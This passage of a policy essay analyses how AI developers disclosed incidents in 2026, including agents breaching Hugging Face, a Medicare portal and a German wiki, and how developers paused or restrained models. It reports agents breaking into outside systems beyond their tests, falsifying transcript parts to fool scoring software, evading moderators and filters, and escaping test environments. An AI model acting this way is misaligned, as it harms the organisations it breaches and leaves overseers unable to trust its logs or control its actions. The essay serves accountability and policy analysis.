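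The recipient of a disclosure may also prefer secrecy. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". His staff were still checking how far the agent had gone, and that justified a short delay. But a developer that accepted such a condition might have to stay silent for as long as the government found the matter embarrassing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

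### How long each disclosure took

OpenAI also kept quiet about what it now calls the "wiki incident". On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity had stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

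Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, beginning in April. After a press report, Google confirmed around 19 September that its Gemini model had reached outside systems during a test in May.

| Case | Event to discovery by the developer | Discovery to telling those affected | Discovery to publication | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 7 to 9 days | Same day | 1 day | Hugging Face |
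| OpenAI and Medicare, 19 June (Australian date) | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | Australian government |
| OpenAI and the German wiki, by June | Unclear | Unclear | Weeks, according to Reuters | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic and three organisations, from April | Unclear, but at most four months | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini test, May | Unclear, but under five months | Unclear | Unclear | The press |

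OpenAI's quickest disclosure came when the victim had already gone public and knew the name of an OpenAI server. In its other two cases, where outsiders didn't yet know, OpenAI took weeks and somebody else published first. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding the incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected. But a victim needs to know that its systems were breached well before it needs to know why. Kwon accepted that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

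The table probably makes developers look more secretive than they are, because cases that outsiders expose attract the most attention. By 18 September, OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents itself. But the table can't include any case that everyone involved has kept quiet.

### Did California's law require a report?

None of the five cases clearly meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest, but because nobody was hurt, it could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

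There is some evidence of deception. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. But wherever the agents' written reasoning discussed such tampering, the aim was to fool the software that scored the test, not the people running it. OpenAI could also argue that the law exempts deception during an evaluation, but that argument looks weak because the exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking ability. The state would still have to show that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

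If the attack did qualify, the deadline would depend on whose knowledge counts as discovery. Counting fifteen days from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the deadline would be 4 August. It would be 12 July, in the middle of the attack, if the count started on 27 June, when responders first linked suspicious activity to the test.

The other cases are further from the definition:

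- The Medicare agent got round a foreign government's restrictions, which aren't its developer's controls.
- The agents on the German wiki evaded the site's moderators, who don't work for OpenAI.
- The Anthropic and Google cases involved no known injury, so they would qualify only with evidence that a model had deceived its developer.

No report to California about any of the five incidents is publicly known. The reports are confidential, so this is weak evidence that nobody filed one. Their contents go to state legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). Members of the public can report incidents to the same state office, so Hugging Face or the researchers who found the wiki posts could have filed a report. The developers might also have described these events in their confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

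European rules leave a similar gap. The Next Web notes that the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into the Code's categories for security breaches or serious harm. OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment (AI behaviour that its developers did not intend), according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

OpenAI then promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Under the longer deadline, the Medicare breach would have become public by 28 August, almost four weeks before it did. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has met its deadlines.

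### What publication made possible

Outsiders corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Wijk and his two colleagues examined more than a thousand transcripts during their six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could make it accept answers they hadn't earned.

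OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day as theirs and still described the attack as a search for solutions. The two descriptions call for different remedies. A developer whose agents steal answers can store the answers more securely, but if the agents try to deceive the scorer, the developer also has to ask whether it can trust its own logs, which investigators and regulators would rely on after an incident.

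OpenAI's August report also corrected the company's first statement, in July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the report, the alert on 19 July concerned different activity, and the connection to the attack emerged when OpenAI compared notes with Hugging Face. Without Hugging Face's own investigation, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the connection.

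Other companies seem to have started looking too. Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models, notified OpenAI on 29 July that models in one of its tests had reached the public internet through a configuration mistake. According to OpenAI, the test's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches the following day. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the attack on Hugging Face and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. This is the kind of learning that Kolt and colleagues hoped for, and it didn't need a formal exchange between developers, though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it.

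Hugging Face's disclosure also revealed a problem that developers might not have noticed. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted defenders.

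OpenAI has also changed how it handles incidents. It is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who has to respond and who can stop a test. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands what happened. When an agent breached a system in New South Wales in the autumn, OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours, compared with at least 29 days in the Medicare case. This is only one case, and the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time, but it shows that OpenAI could have given notice much sooner in the Medicare case.

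### What stayed hidden

The outside investigators could not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident. The terms of their review excluded the earlier episodes in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the review's general scope and terms. The investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. But only OpenAI has explained why the test continued after the alert of 27 June, and its explanation doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons.

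Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents. Outsiders therefore can't judge how far those instructions encouraged the agents to keep going when a task was impossible. Forlini found Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, notably more technical than OpenAI's.

Most of the incidents remain out of public view. In late July, OpenAI mentioned four accounts on outside services that its agents had used during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more from other tests. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The total grew at least partly because OpenAI searched so hard. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to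 have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data. The review covers tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A developer that searched less would have found fewer incidents, so the total is a poor basis for comparing companies.

At the Australian hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency, which shows that outside detection can't be relied on. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. The Australian government has been considering whether the breach broke the law, and the case has strengthened its argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

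American inquiries have added less to the public record. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the Hugging Face breach in September, and at the end of that month a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither Hawley nor the agency seems to have published findings by December.

METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and others expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

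### How aviation handles near misses

Airlines once had a similar problem. On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an air traffic clearance and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

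In 1976 the American aviation regulator responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA rather than to the regulator, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, decides for itself what to examine and publishes its findings.

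Aviation keeps near misses confidential and makes the findings about accidents public. California does almost the opposite with AI, since its incident reports are confidential and few near misses qualify for reporting. By aviation's standards, the attack on Hugging Face was an accident and warranted investigators who could choose their own scope.

The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June was closer to a near miss. If OpenAI had reported it confidentially after the alert of 27 June, other developers could have checked their own systems for something similar. An outsider might also have asked, two weeks before the attack, why the test was still running.

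The comparison with aviation has limits. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but anonymity is much harder with only a handful of frontier developers. Many near misses in the air also harm nobody, whereas an agent that enters a company's computers has already affected someone, who needs to be told immediately even if the public doesn't.

### Does prompt disclosure punish the candid?

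Some developers may conclude from OpenAI's experience that they should say as little as possible. After OpenAI came forward, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) asked why nobody was charging the company under American computer crime law. It compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped, and whose author was convicted under the same law. OpenAI has since had to apologise to a parliament and face official inquiries, while a rival that never searched its logs could truthfully say it had found nothing.

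Much of the anger, however, was about delay. Albanese called the breach unacceptable, but he also stressed that the portal's data was "non-sensitive" and criticised OpenAI for taking so long to report it. Hugging Face, which heard from OpenAI on the day the company made the connection, publicly thanked it for its cooperation. The cases also differ in other ways, since a national health system is a more sensitive victim than a technology company, but they suggest that a prompt admission draws less criticism than a late one.

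That isn't enough to make disclosure cheaper than concealment when the chance of exposure is low, as it apparently was with Medicare. Suppose that admitting a breach costs a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, while being caught hiding one costs $50 million. Hiding it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Adding California's maximum fine of $1 million to the cost of being caught lowers that threshold only to 19.6%. Halving the cost of a prompt admission lowers it to 10%, and a $50 million fine for concealment would then lower it to 5%.

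A law could do both by treating developers leniently for incidents they report quickly and punishing concealment heavily. Aviation's rule works roughly this way for unintentional violations. The leniency should apply to the regulator's penalties, not to claims from people whose systems the agents entered, since those people did nothing to deserve the loss. The law would also have to require developers to search their records for incidents.

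## Do warnings change what developers do?

Warnings have changed what AI developers do, but mostly for a few weeks at a time and often only after something had gone wrong. Between May 2025 and November 2026, developers added safeguards before anyone had proved a danger, and they also paused training and withheld a finished model. In the same period, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

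### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to apply stated safeguards or stop if a model reaches a capability threshold. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who expect them in 20 years can accept the same promise, because it takes effect only when a model reaches the threshold.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits Anthropic as the first company to publish a policy of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because nobody knew what models several generations away would need.

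The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how the commitment has changed since:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more tests, no longer automatically to stricter safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reach that level |
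| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to stop on its own if safeguards are inadequate |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause in cases the policy doesn't list |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research doesn't count as crossed while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be |

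Anthropic gives a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, it thought that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model. But most of the changes loosened the policy, which fits the industry-wide pattern Zhu found.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade others to act. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would apply its safeguards and show the evidence to rivals and governments. Anthropic (2026) explains why this didn't work.

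The tests were too ambiguous to show how high the risk was. Anthropic's models came to pass most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. The company applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to convince others.

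Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

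Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone might have taken a job there because of the pledge. GovAI, by contrast, thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

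Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and announcing the change in February was better than breaking the pledge on the day it applied. But the critics are right that withdrawing the pledge did harm. A pledge to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before then. Nobody learned whether Anthropic would have kept it, and a rival or a government now has less reason to believe the next one.

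### When would Anthropic and OpenAI still hold back?

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. They concern "highly capable" models, which the policy originally defined as able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. What Anthropic has to do depends on its competitors:

- If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
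- If competitors are close and all of them can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If competitors are close and one of them is careless, Anthropic makes no commitment to delay.

A company is most tempted to cut corners when a careless rival is close behind. In the April revision, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. There is one procedural safeguard. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report that makes this case.

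OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, has a similar clause. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

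These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. If every company has such a clause, one careless release could lead several others to lower their standards, each citing the one before. Even a false rumour about a rival's safeguards might have this effect, unless someone independent can check it.

### Cases in which developers acted

The table lists the clearest cases, what each seems to have cost, and what probably decided it.

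| Date | Action | What the developer gave up | Probable cause | Evidence for that cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution | The cost of building and running them | Prior commitment | Fairly strong |
| August 2026 | OpenAI restricts Astra | Some internal work; public access to its strongest hacking abilities | Prior commitment, after a test result | Moderate |
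| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and holds back its largest planned run | About two weeks | Incident and test result | Fairly strong |
| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Incident | Fairly strong |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | Unclear | Incident | Strong |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Test result, perhaps with public pressure | Moderate |
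| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | Forecast of future risk, perhaps with pressure from staff | Weak |

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A written commitment seems to have mattered at Anthropic, whose policy had specified the safeguards before the model existed. Anthropic says that to comply, it developed better filters for dangerous questions and answers, though it might have built them anyway to protect its reputation. It also describes the burden as reasonable, so the case shows that a commitment can work when it isn't too burdensome to keep.

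OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. On 3 September it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, so the company was broadly doing what it had said it would. But its agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and without that attack OpenAI might have interpreted the same test result less cautiously.

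On 18 August, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies had recently discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which is the most obvious explanation for the timing.

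By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI was responding to something that had already happened. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave outsiders no way to tell when that condition had been met.

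GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a warning that arrived in time. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, said that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company therefore found the fault before any customer did. But it made the decision during its most embarrassing month, so it is unclear whether the same result would have stopped a release a year earlier.

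On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic first wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a pause in general releases, but Axios reports only that Anthropic had pushed its release schedule back.

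If Amodei's account is right, this is the only case on the list in which a judgement about future models was enough. Other explanations are possible. On 5 November, METR had published its finding about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of the Axios story, says many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Investors may also have mattered. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before the announcement, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and a delay could either reassure or alarm new shareholders.

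The delay was partial, since smaller research projects continued. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would have used up almost half of it.

A list of actions can't show how often developers ignore warnings. In one possible example, METR thought that the models Anthropic had in July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning level for automated research, but Anthropic disagreed and announced no delay to its next model until the end of November.

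### Why two careful companies might still race

Two developers may both prefer that neither rushes and still end up rushing. Suppose each chooses between being careful and rushing, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for A and then for B:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both are careful. But a careful company gets nothing if its rival rushes, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will be careful, being careful is worth 2 to A on average and rushing is worth 2.5, so A rushes. Being careful is the better choice only if A thinks that chance is above 67%.

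Mutual visibility solves this version of the problem. If evaluators inside each company can confirm that the other is being careful, neither has a reason to rush. But if they find that B is rushing, A will rush too.

Now suppose that rushing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market. Each company then does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. If A sees that B is being careful, A learns only that it can win by rushing.

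Visibility can still help if the companies can respond to each other over time. If the payoffs are monthly and B secretly rushes, it gains 1 a month (5 instead of 4) until A notices and rushes too. After that, B loses 2 a month (2 instead of 4). If A takes three months to notice and the race lasts a year, B gains 3 and then loses 18, so cheating leaves it worse off. If the race lasts only four months, B gains 3 and loses 2, so it comes out ahead. Inspections that deter cheating in a long race can therefore fail in a short one, and automated research could make the race short.

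None of this restrains a third developer that refuses inspection. The other two may trust each other completely and still rush because of it.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

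John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. This could matter in the first version of the game, because each company needs to believe that the other would rather be careful. People give up little by signing, and most employees don't decide what their company does. But the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who have more influence than most.

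On 12 September, Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that safety work has time to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this.
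3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports.

It makes sense to set up checks before agreeing on limits, because companies can't hold each other to a limit until someone can check whether they are keeping to it. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

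The heads of rival companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, but they didn't all mean the same thing by this. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about dangers inside a company, such as the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

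### Objections from Meta, Washington and Beijing

On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can wait without an agreement, and Anthropic did the same in November. But these delays were short, so they don't show that a company would wait for a year while its rivals carried on.

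According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". This amounts to saying that the real game is the second version, in which rushing is the better choice whatever the other side does. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made the opposite complaint, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

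Amodei replies to Trump that the United States is far enough ahead to accept some delay. He estimates that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead. But the extra year or two that he hopes for is longer than the whole lead. Unless export controls widen the gap considerably, a slowdown of that length needs China's agreement, which he expects to be the hardest part of his plan to achieve.

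Developers also face practical obstacles. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition produced much of the progress the companies now want to slow, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety.

### What has happened since October

The companies have produced more detailed proposals but no agreement. In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

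In November, Pachocki proposed a way to measure a speed limit on AI development. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain score for predicting the next piece of a text until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives OpenAI's scores as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models, where lower is better. The article calls the measure perplexity, but perplexity as usually defined can't fall below 1, so the figures must use another scale.

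A common measure would make a limit easier to check than a promise to "slow down". But Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, and he concedes that techniques that help a model reason can make it more capable without changing the score. Companies would also have to trust each other's figures or let someone verify them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed that Congress turn the slowdown into law. The outline includes risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on self-improvement and overall pace. According to Ya Libnan's repost, it suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If each generation took four months and depended entirely on the one before, the wait would lengthen each generation to six or seven months. The real effect would be smaller, because developers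 could keep working with the older model while they waited.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each one. This would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it would remove much of the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to abandon its own commitment.

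David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. This is a fair concern about how to write the law, and legislators can address it by exempting small developers from most duties, as California did in SB 53. An exemption has a drawback too, since some safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

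Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that the safety standards it wants them to copy are still woefully inadequate. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't name a test result that would trigger the stop and that others could check.

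By 2 December, Congress had passed none of this. Anthropic is due to start pre-training its next model in January, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by then. Outsiders could judge that decision much better if Anthropic published beforehand how much improvement it requires.
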